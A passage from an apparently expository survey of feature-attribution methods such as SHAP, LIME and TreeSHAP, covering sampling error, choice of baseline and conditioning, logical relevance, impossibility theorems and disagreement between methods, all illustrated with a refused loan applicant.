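where σᵢ² and σⱼ² measure how much each feature's contribution varies from sample to sample, and z is about 2 for the 5% level. If the gap between the scores is half as large, the program needs four times as many samples. This lets the program save effort on clear cases. When it explained one prediction about income, marital status won so easily that the first 100 samples were enough, and the program spent its remaining queries on features whose order was in doubt. If two scores are exactly equal, no number of samples will separate them, and a letter that ranks one above the other is inventing a difference.

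Other researchers attach a range to each score. In 2020, Covert and Lee derived a way to estimate KernelSHAP's sampling error. A year later, Slack and colleagues proposed Bayesian credible intervals, ranges that should contain the true score with a stated probability. Either method would give the loan applicant more information than the score of 0.29 alone.

But such a range covers only sampling error, and a provider can reduce that error while moving further from the quantity it claims to report. Hwang and colleagues show this with K-means, which replaces the background data with a few representative rows. K-means made the explanations vary much less between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit they were three to eight times as far from explanations based on the full training data as those based on 100 random rows were. For a decision tree, the top three features differed substantially from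 the full-data version in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that the compressed background defines a different Shapley value, so the K-means scores are not simply bad estimates of the original one. An applicant who wasn't told this would still compare herself with the wrong population.

Preprocessing can also matter more than sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines the effect of sorting numerical features, such as age, into bands. Accuracy on held-out data and the top three features stayed the same, but the sizes of KernelSHAP's scores shifted by up to 59 times its own sampling noise. A reader who wanted to know how much age mattered would have received a different answer, possibly with a narrow range around it that made it look reliable.

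### LIME's random neighbours and kernel width

LIME's artificial inputs are random as well, and its choice of features can magnify the randomness. One common version picks features one at a time, each time taking the feature most closely related to what the earlier picks left unexplained. If chance decides an early pick, it also affects the later ones. A modified version, S-LIME, keeps drawing artificial inputs until each pick is settled. When Goldwasser and Hooker ran an adjusted form of S-LIME on the same five datasets, it could settle the first two features on all of them, but the first five features on only three.

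More artificial inputs don't help with the kernel width, which sets how much less the distant inputs count. With two features and two equally common bands each, LIME's coefficient for income works out as

b = (A + w·B) / (1 + w).

Here A is the effect of sharing the applicant's income band among people who also share her debt band, B is the same effect among people who don't, and w is the weight of an artificial applicant who differs in one band. In the loan table A is 0.6 and B is 0.5, which are close enough that the width hardly matters.

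For another applicant, A might be −0.1 and B might be 0.3, because a low income counts against people in one debt band and in favour of people in the other. LIME's default width of 1.06 makes w equal to 0.64 and gives a coefficient of about 0.06, which means that low income raised her risk of refusal. A width of 0.5 makes w equal to 0.14 and gives −0.05, which means that low income lowered it. Rerunning LIME at either width would only confirm the result for that width. The narrower width gives more weight to people like her and less to people in general, so a letter that reports either coefficient should state how wide a neighbourhood it describes.

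### Exact scores for trees

For some models, a program can compute SHAP scores without sampling. In a linear model, filling in missing features independently gives feature i the score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A model with only eight or ten features has few enough subsets that the program can try them all.

The most useful case is a model built from decision trees, which TreeSHAP handles. To find v(S) for one tree, TreeSHAP starts at the top and follows the applicant's branch wherever the tree splits on a feature in S. Where the tree splits on a feature not in S, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. It then adds up the weighted outputs. It processes all the subsets together instead of repeating the walk for each. A model made of many trees adds their outputs, so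 TreeSHAP can add the scores from each tree.

TreeSHAP therefore removes the random error, but it does not settle how to fill in missing features. The branch shares depend on how that particular tree splits the training examples, and two trees that always give the same answers can split them differently. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the assumption so unclear that they asked Lundberg, who replied that the method assumes the features follow the distribution generated by the tree. A later version of TreeSHAP fills in missing features from background data, independently of the known features, and the two versions can give different exact scores for the same applicant.

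### An unused feature that gets half the credit

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, to show how much depends on the filling. The model's output is x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The input to explain is (1,1), where the output is 1.

Independent filling draws a missing feature's value from the background data, ignoring the known one. Conditioning draws it only from background rows that match the known value. If x2 = 1 is known, for instance, x1 must also be 1.

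| Known features | Average output, independent filling | Average output, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, learning x1 adds 1/2 in either order and learning x2 adds nothing, so the scores are 1/2 and 0. With conditioning, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each scores 1/4, even though the model never uses x2.

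Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning. Because conditioning is hard to compute, KernelSHAP approximates it by independent filling, which gives the same result only if the features are unrelated. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, KernelSHAP's score of 0 for x2 is an error. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. In their view, a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes those features in the outside world, so to find an input's effect one should set it by hand and leave the others alone, as an experimenter would. Independent filling does this. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, calling conditioning fundamentally flawed when features are correlated.

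Sundararajan and Najmi found the problem in real data too. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditioning gave nonzero scores to the other seven. If a bank obeys a law against using nationality, conditioning could still give nationality a large score, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the bank had broken the law.

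They also describe a practical difficulty with conditioning on the raw data. If nobody else in the data shares the applicant's exact income, debt or age, conditioning on any one of these leaves only her row. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Grouping similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

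The case for conditioning is that independent filling creates unrealistic inputs. In the small example, it runs the model on (1,0), which never occurs. In a real application, it might run the model on a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model learned nothing about such people, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, but they count towards the explanation of an ordinary applicant. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) therefore argues that explanations should use only realistic inputs, and proposes ways to learn what realistic values look like. Kumar and colleagues add that a dishonest provider can exploit the weakness with a model that discriminates among real people but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP tries.

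Conditioning also has a problem, because its scores depend on how many features someone chooses to list. In the example, x1 scores 1/2 if it is the only feature listed and 1/4 if x2 is listed as well. With a third identical feature, it would score 1/6, even though the model had not changed. Kumar and colleagues consider neither option satisfactory and advise against using Shapley values to explain models except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear meaning.

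Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that both methods are right for different purposes. Suppose the model in the small example instead returned x2, or the average of x1 and x2. Its output would stay the same for every real input. Conditioning would still give x1 and x2 scores of 1/4 each, because it describes the relationship between the features and the output in the data. Independent filling would give them 0 and 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 each for the second, because it describes how each model computes its output.

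Chen and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each method's scores, then went down each ranking, setting one feature after another to its average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the score that independent filling gives it.

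The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers chose 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those, and trained a linear model that keeps few features. Ranking genes by conditioning recovered more of the 40 than ranking them without it. When several genes carry the same information, such a model may keep one and drop the one that matters, and conditioning gives the dropped gene some credit. A different kind of linear model, which spreads weight over related genes, can provide the same benefit without conditioning.

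Independent filling seems the better choice for the loan applicant. She wants to know what the bank's model did with her application, and a feature the model never read can't have been a reason for refusing her. Conditioning would be useful to someone who suspected the model was using postcode as a proxy for nationality, since it would show that nationality carried information about the output. Independent filling can still create unrealistic inputs, so a careful provider would also check how strongly its scores depend on them.

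Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a third option, comparing the applicant with one stated baseline and taking every missing value from it. For the small model and a baseline of (0,0), this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. The recipient then knows what the comparison is, and an unused feature always scores zero. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and mixing its values with hers can also produce unrealistic applicants. More broadly, they argue that the theorem about the Shapley value proves less than many users think. For a given definition of v(S), only one set of scores meets the conditions, but the theorem doesn't determine which definition to use.

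### Exact scores that hide what forced the prediction

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) make a more fundamental complaint about SHAP scores, which applies even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. They compare the scores with a logical test of relevance. The test looks for sets of features whose values, once fixed, determine the prediction regardless of the other features' values. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it means the rest no longer determine the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

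A model that computes "x1 OR NOT x2" outputs 1 if x1 is 1 or x2 is 0. At (1,1) it outputs 1. Fixing x1 at 1 forces this output, but fixing x2 at 1 does not, because the output at (0,1) is 0. The only minimal set is therefore {x1}, and x2 is irrelevant.

If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. It rises to 1 when x1 = 1 is known, falls to 1/2 when only x2 = 1 is known, and is 1 when both are known. The scores are

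φ₁ = ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − ½) = 3/8,

φ₂ = ½(½ − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = −1/8.

SHAP thus reports that x2 counted against the output, although changing x2 in this case would have made no difference.

A relevant feature can also score zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two features and the following outputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
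|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1) the output is 1, and x1 = 1 alone guarantees it. The average output is 3/4. Learning x1 first raises the expected output by 1/4, to 1. Learning x2 first raises it to 5/4, and learning x1 then lowers it by 1/4. The two contributions of x1 cancel, so x1 scores 0, while x2 scores 1/4. A person who received these scores would conclude that only x2 mattered, when only x1 did.

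The case works because the two outputs in the x1 = 0 rows affect the averages but not what happens when x1 is 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues replace these outputs with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which gives the table when α is 1/4. For any nonzero α, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores α. A model's designer could therefore make the irrelevant feature's score as large as they liked.

Several papers report similar cases. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and others in which the relevant feature scores zero while the irrelevant one doesn't. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in true-or-false functions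 with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases for models whose output changes smoothly. These results don't show how often the problem occurs in models that banks or hospitals use.

### The reply that SHAP answers another question

Defenders of SHAP can answer that it is meant to measure how much each feature moves the average output, not to find what forces an output. In the first example, learning that x2 is 1 does lower the expected output while x1 is unknown. Sarpong and Commey's view supports this reply. They think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, because each follows from different assumptions about what importance means. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading whenever they conflict with relevance, which assumes that the scores should measure relevance.

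The loan table shows how both sides can be right. If the bank refuses everyone whose refusal probability is above 0.50, the applicant's low income guarantees refusal whatever her debt, so her debt is irrelevant to the decision. But SHAP gives debt a score of 0.09 because it raised the probability. If SHAP were explaining the yes-or-no decision instead, it would give debt a score of 0. In this case, the bank can remove the conflict by saying which output it is explaining.

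The reply works less well for the relevant feature that scores zero. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that people have taken a score of 0 to mean no contribution since the early work on such scores in 2010. In the example, x1 contributes in both orders and scores 0 only because the two contributions cancel. A reader can't tell this case from one in which the model never uses x1, so the score may be a correct average but a poor basis for a letter.

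The test of relevance also has a weakness, because it counts every possible input equally. Suppose low income leads to refusal for everyone except a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, a person who cannot exist. Because of that exception, low income alone doesn't guarantee refusal, so the test must also include age or employment. SHAP would give the exception almost no weight. For models with numerical outputs, someone must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction, and that choice can affect which features are relevant.

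### Redefined scores and the cost of logic

Marques-Silva and colleagues don't want to give up the Shapley formula. They keep it and replace the average output by

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S forces the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

This resembles the way political scientists measure power in a voting body, where a member matters if their vote can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. In both small examples, the new definition gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. An irrelevant feature scores exactly 0, even when the program samples only some of the orders, because adding it to a set never changes the set's value.

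Deciding whether a set forces the prediction takes the most computation. For decision trees and several other kinds of model, algorithms can do this in a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For other models, a program has to translate the model into logical formulas and search for an exception among all possible inputs. Such a proof would be stronger than any sampled score, since it would establish that no change in the applicant's debt could have helped her. But Marques-Silva and colleagues accept that the search is unlikely to scale to large models, especially because the Shapley formula requires it for many different sets.

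Their own tool, nuSHAP, therefore checks only whether any input in a sample has the same values for the features in S but a different prediction. This is faster and requires no access to the inside of the model. They say the result is accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. In the "x1 OR NOT x2" example, only the input (0,1) produces a 0. If it were missing from the sample, every output would be 1, and the tool would give both features a score of 0.

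The team compared the two tools' rankings on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, giving nuSHAP the same samples as SHAP. A similarity score of 1 means the top features match perfectly. The average score was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, under 0.4 for census records used to predict income, under 0.1 for an insurance dataset with 85 features, and 0 for the digits. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on several of the smaller datasets. These results show only that the two definitions lead to different rankings in practice, although the team takes them as evidence against SHAP. When the sample covers very few of the possible inputs to an 85-feature model, nuSHAP's ranking may also be wrong about what forces the prediction.

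### Trusting SHAP where an additive model does as well

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace many of SHAP's failures to interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. They compare SHAP with an additive model, which has the form

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

In an additive model, each feature has its own curve, and the prediction is the sum of the values on the curves. People can read such a model directly because the effect of one feature, such as income, doesn't depend on the value of another, such as debt.

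Any model can be split into an average, a separate effect for each feature, and an effect for each pair or larger group of features. The Shapley value divides each group effect equally among the features in the group. In the example where the relevant feature scored zero, the separate effects at (1,1) are 1/4 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, and the effect of the pair is −1/2. Each feature gets half of the pair's effect, so x1 scores 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 and x2 scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The recipient sees only these totals and can't recover the effects that produced them. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP scores are a reliable basis for testing claims about a class of models only if none of the models has group effects.

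They turn this into a practical check, in which the provider trains an additive model on the same data as the black box. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy or predictions, SHAP explanations for that dataset can generally be trusted. Otherwise, the black box is probably using interactions that the scores don't show.

| Task | Black box | Additive model | Additive model with interactions |
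|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for rental bikes (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Type of tree on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Species of bird in a photograph (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For the bikes, the hour of the day has different effects on working days and weekends, which a separate curve for each feature can't express. The additive model did slightly better than the black box once it could include effects of small groups of features. The same was true for the trees, where altitude and soil type carry overlapping information. For the birds, the additive model treated patches of the photograph as features, and even groups of nine patches left a large gap. Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies what the image network does, though they acknowledge that someone might design a better additive model for images.

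The check is less strict than the theorem behind it. Enouen and Liu define missing features by conditioning, and under that definition correlated features count as interacting even if the model just adds them up. The model that outputs x1, on data where x2 always equals x1, is additive and passes the check perfectly, but conditioning still gives half the credit to x2, which the model doesn't use. Similar accuracy is also weaker evidence than similar predictions, because two models can be right equally often about different people.

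The loan model would do well on the stronger version of the check, since an additive model can match all four refusal probabilities in the table to within 0.025. SHAP passes the check most clearly in cases like this, where a provider needs it least because an additive model could replace the black box. The bank could decide with the additive model and read the applicant's reasons directly from the curves for income and debt, as Rudin recommends. Enouen and Liu also favour this when accuracy is equal.

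## Proofs that attribution scores can be no better than guessing

Suppose the bank computes the applicant's SHAP scores exactly. Income has a high score, so she wonders whether earning a little more would lower her risk of refusal next time. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee her a better answer than a coin toss if all she knows about the model is that it comes from a flexible class, such as neural networks.

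### Two models with the same score

The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus either its output at the baseline or its average output over the background data. It is linear if each feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for the two models. The proof needs linearity only for additive models, where each feature must get the score it would get if its own curve were the whole model. SHAP with independent filling has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth models. The proof doesn't cover SHAP with conditioning, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for it.

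A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g, whose slope there is 3 − 4 = −1. Someone who has only the score can't tell which model they have. Querying the model at x = 1.1 distinguishes the two, because f returns 1.1 and g returns 0.88.

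The score of 1 is correct for both models as a comparison between the input and the baseline. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict what a small change will do.

### How to build a model for any score

Bilodeau and colleagues study rules that take a score and answer "rising" or "falling", perhaps with the help of a coin toss. They judge each rule by its lowest chance of being right on any rising model and its lowest chance on any falling model. They prove that, for any rule, these two chances add up to at most 1. A coin toss alone reaches that total, with one half for each, and so does answering "rising" every time.

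The proof fixes a model's behavior near the input, then adjusts its behavior further away to produce the desired attribution score. Suppose the input is x = 1 and "near" means between 0.8 and 1.2. One model equals x in that range and another equals 2 − x, so both output 1 at the input. Between 0 and 0.8, each model follows a straight line, which can have any slope.

| Model between 0.8 and 1.2 | Output at 0.8 | Slope from 0 to 0.8 | Output at 0 | Score |
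|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (rising) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 − x (falling) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| x (rising) | 0.8 | −5.25 | 5 | −4 |
| 2 − x (falling) | 1.2 | −4.75 | 5 | −4 |

Choosing the right slope can give either model any score, so both models can have the same score. A rule that uses only the score must then treat them alike, and any gain on one model comes with an equal loss on the other. If the method uses background data instead of a single baseline, the slope shifts the average output in the same way. For several features, the proof uses linearity to build a separate curve for each feature.

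The construction needs background data outside the range the user is asking about, and a single training row can be enough. It also needs a class of models, such as ReLU networks, that can behave either way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Linear models can't do this, and their scores do show the slope. Asking about a smaller range doesn't help, since the baseline still lies outside it. The gradient doesn't depend on the baseline, and it gives the right answer whenever the change is small enough.

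A bank could also rule out the falling models by building its model so that a higher income never raises the refusal probability. That would settle the direction of the effect, but not its size. A model that rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.8 and then stays flat never falls and also gets a score of 1, yet a small increase in x at x = 1 doesn't change its output.

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, so it doesn't show how often scores are misleading for ordinary models. They can mislead even for a very simple model, such as f(x) = ax² − x at the input 1, with background values of −0.8 and 0.8 equally often. The score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, that happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the probability of opposite signs lies between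 25% and 50% for a family of such curves.

### Trained networks on two practical tasks

Researchers do use scores in ways the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But as the construction above shows, a model can respond steeply to a feature whose score is zero.

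To find out whether ordinary training avoids the problem, the team used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and explained 20 test examples per network. For every feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the example in which only that feature varied, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The model's outputs on these copies gave them the true answers for two tasks:

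- In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output. The team checked whether the score predicted the better direction.
- In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The team checked whether the size of the score predicted which features moved the output more than 80% of comparison cases did.

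The researchers tried 40 cut-offs for each method so that the result would not depend on one bad choice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, averaged gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks but not on others, and on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that networks for tabular data are often simple enough that the slope at one point still holds some distance away.

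These networks were trained normally on real data, so the problem is not confined to models built for a proof. But the tasks favour local methods because they involve small changes, whereas SHAP compares the input with the whole background. The experiments also used a version of LIME that, unlike the standard program for tables, fitted a line to nearby feature values without sorting them into bands. Its better results may not carry over to the version a bank would probably use.

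### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then query the model about it. To find out whether a higher income would help the applicant, the bank can raise the income figure and run the model again, without computing an attribution score.

Testing the model directly can also take fewer queries than computing attributions. In the experiments on tabular data, SHAP used up to 500 subsets and 100 background rows, or as many as 50,000 queries for one explanation. Finding the true answers directly took 20 queries per feature, or 200 for an applicant with ten features.

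The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may have to change together. Suppose the features run from 0 to 1 and the output can't change faster than they do. Three evenly spaced queries are enough to find out whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01 or more. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. That figure assumes the effect shows up well inside the range. If it appears only when all ten features have risen by nearly the full amount, the same sampling needs about a thousand times as many queries.

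The applicant also cannot query the model directly, having no access to it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove bounds on the number of queries needed by outsiders who can pool decisions and explanations.

### Duplicate features and retrained models

Bilodeau and colleagues study a fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* deals with a problem that arises when the bank retrains its model and some features are strongly correlated.

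Suppose the bank records both monthly and annual salary, and the annual figure is always twelve times the monthly one. One training run produces a model that uses only the annual figure, and another produces a model that uses only the monthly figure. The two models give the same output for every real applicant, but SHAP with independent filling credits only the figure each model uses, as it did with the identical inputs x1 and x2.

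The theorem concerns three properties that someone might want from a ranking of features by importance:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- A complete ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up, which is what completeness means in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

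No ranking of the two salary figures can be complete, stable and faithful at once. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say the annual figure. A stable ranking must keep it first after retraining, but the second model uses the monthly figure and not the annual one, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If the ranking puts the monthly figure first, it is unfaithful to the first model for the same reason. The general proof applies this argument to any two features whose order of importance is reversed between equally good models.

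The authors also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from one assumption, that models with opposite rankings exist. Whether they exist for a particular bank's data can only be determined by examining that data.

The paper's numerical predictions require further assumptions about boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the earlier ones. Under these assumptions, when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one should appear in about 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the assumptions describe real boosted trees poorly in this case, although the proof is valid.

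### How often the order changes

To see how common the problem is, the authors trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair of correlated features changed order between models in more than 10% of cases. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Because one such pair was enough to count a dataset, these figures don't mean that most of a typical ranking is unreliable. In a separate test, 168 of 435 pairs were unstable in a breast cancer dataset, but only one of 28 was unstable in a dataset of Californian house prices.

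Correlation alone does not make the order unstable. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but changed order only 2% of the time, because one feature clearly mattered more. In data on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, no correlated pair had an unstable order. The applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much as credit history.

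The main reason given in a refusal letter is most likely to vary between models when several features measure nearly the same thing. The authors simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason would have depended on which model the bank used.

### What averaging over many models gives up

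The paper's remedy, DASH, trains many models, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each one, and averages the results across models. With the two salary figures, models that give more weight to one offset those that give more weight to the other, so the figures tie. The bank still decides with a single model. In the loan simulation, averaging over 25 models gave every refused applicant a stable main reason, though for 12% this was a tie between kinds of income.

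Some pairs need far more than 25 models. For the order of two features to come out wrong at most 5% of the time, the number required is about

M = 2.71 · (σ / Δ)²,

where Δ is the average gap between their scores and σ measures how much that gap varies from model to model. For tumour perimeter and area, Δ is only about 0.15 times σ, so the formula gives 120 models. With 25 models, their order still changed about 30% of the time. Training 120 small models on a table of applicants may be affordable, but training 120 copies of a large neural network usually isn't.

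A tie gives up faithfulness as the paper defines it, though the paper presents it as giving up only completeness. If the model that refused the applicant relies only on her annual salary, a faithful ranking has to put annual salary first, and a tie doesn't. The paper's claim holds only under a weaker definition, in which a ranking is faithful if it never reverses the model's order.

This matters to the applicant because her refusal came from only one of the models, and an average can give half the credit to a figure that model never used. DASH better suits a researcher who wants to know what models trained on such data tend to rely on. In the letter, the bank could treat the two salary figures as one reason, because their combined score is the same in both models. This requires no extra training.

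### When an explanation rules something out

These theorems do not rule out that scores are informative about some models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues tried to identify these models in a 2025 paper first titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and later *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They represent what the recipient already knows as a class of possible models. Learning the model's prediction for one input removes every model that predicts something else, and learning the explanation then removes those that would have received a different one. The explanation is informative if the remaining class is less flexible than the class left by the prediction alone.

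They measure flexibility by how well a class F can match random labels:

R(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

Here the xᵢ are n random inputs, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and E is the average over both. The value is high if the class nearly always contains a model that fits the random labels.

If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the gradient is highly informative, because together with the prediction it identifies the model exactly. A decision tree's output is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

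The paper proves similar results for several kinds of explanation. One is the anchor, a rule such as "income under 27,000" together with the share of the people it covers who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable models | models with limited gradients that change gradually |
| SHAP with independent filling | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
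| Anchor with a share below 100% | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with a share of 100% | – | decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest | – | decision trees of any depth |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. But apart from the overall average, her scores depend only on artificial applicants who share at least one of her exact values, such as an income of 24,000 euros. A deep enough tree can treat these artificial applicants separately from everyone else, so it can produce the required scores while giving any outputs to a sample of other applicants. A shallow tree has too few branches to do this.

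The same is true of additive models whose curves are deep trees. SHAP correctly reports what each curve contributes for this applicant, but she can't tell from this what the curve would contribute at other values. So a model could pass the additive check that Enouen and Liu propose and still have scores that don't help her predict the effect of a higher income.

Günther and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues mean different things by information, so their results on gradients may seem to conflict. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. But if the slope can change abruptly, the range in which the prediction holds may include no other real applicant, and Günther and colleagues count only what the recipient learns about other inputs. Their result for gradients becomes positive if the model's gradients are limited in size and the provider also guarantees that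 the gradient changes only gradually within a stated distance of the applicant.

Neither column of the table settles much about the models that banks use. The negative results for trees require unlimited depth, which no real model has. A boosted model with 100 trees, each six splits deep, is equivalent to one tree at most 600 splits deep, so the positive result for SHAP applies to it. But the proof of that result uses a sample of at least 2⁶⁰⁰ inputs, a number with 181 digits. For a single tree three splits deep, eight inputs are enough. An explanation also counts as informative if it reduces flexibility by any amount, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much an explanation reveals.

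They conclude that explanations of this kind, in their current form, are hardly suitable for auditing or regulation unless the provider also states that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This is convincing when the recipient wants to predict other decisions, as the applicant does when she plans what to change, but less so when she only wants to know how the bank's model reached its decision about her. A correct score can describe that calculation without revealing anything about other applicants.

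The bank could also use the table to write the applicant a more useful letter. With a cut-off of 0.50, low income alone guarantees refusal in the loan example, so the bank could tell her that it refuses all applicants who earn under 27,000 euros. This rule is an anchor with a share of 100%, and a single approved applicant who earned less would disprove it.

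## Practitioners faced with explanations that disagree

Few data scientists can prove that an explanation is informative about their model, but they can easily run a second method and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

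### Six measures of disagreement

Nearly all the interviewees thought that the sizes of scores from different methods can't be compared. They would not have called LIME's 0.56 and SHAP's 0.29 for the loan applicant's income a disagreement, because both methods rank income first and give it the same sign. They compared the top features, usually the first five to ten, along with their order and signs. Many also checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

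Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal with the scores below. Positive scores mark features that raised the risk of refusal, and the ranks are based on the size of each score, ignoring its sign.

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | 1 | +0.06 | 4 |
| Debt | +0.20 | 2 | +0.25 | 1 |
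| Age | −0.10 | 3 | +0.09 | 3 |
| Savings | −0.06 | 4 | −0.15 | 2 |
| Years in job | −0.02 | 5 | −0.03 | 5 |

Four of the measures use only the top k features of each list. With k = 3, they give these results:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both lists contain. Both contain debt and age, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts only features that both lists put in the same position. Only age qualifies, which gives 1/3.
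- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. Only debt qualifies, which again gives 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. No feature has both, so it is 0.

The other two measures cover any set of features the user cares about, here all five. Rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 0.30. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, here 6 of 10.

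Scores of 0.67 and 0.6 are little better than chance, since two random orderings of five features would on average score 0.6 for feature agreement and 0.5 for pairwise agreement. A letter based on method A would cite income as the reason, while one based on method B would cite debt.

### Six methods on four datasets

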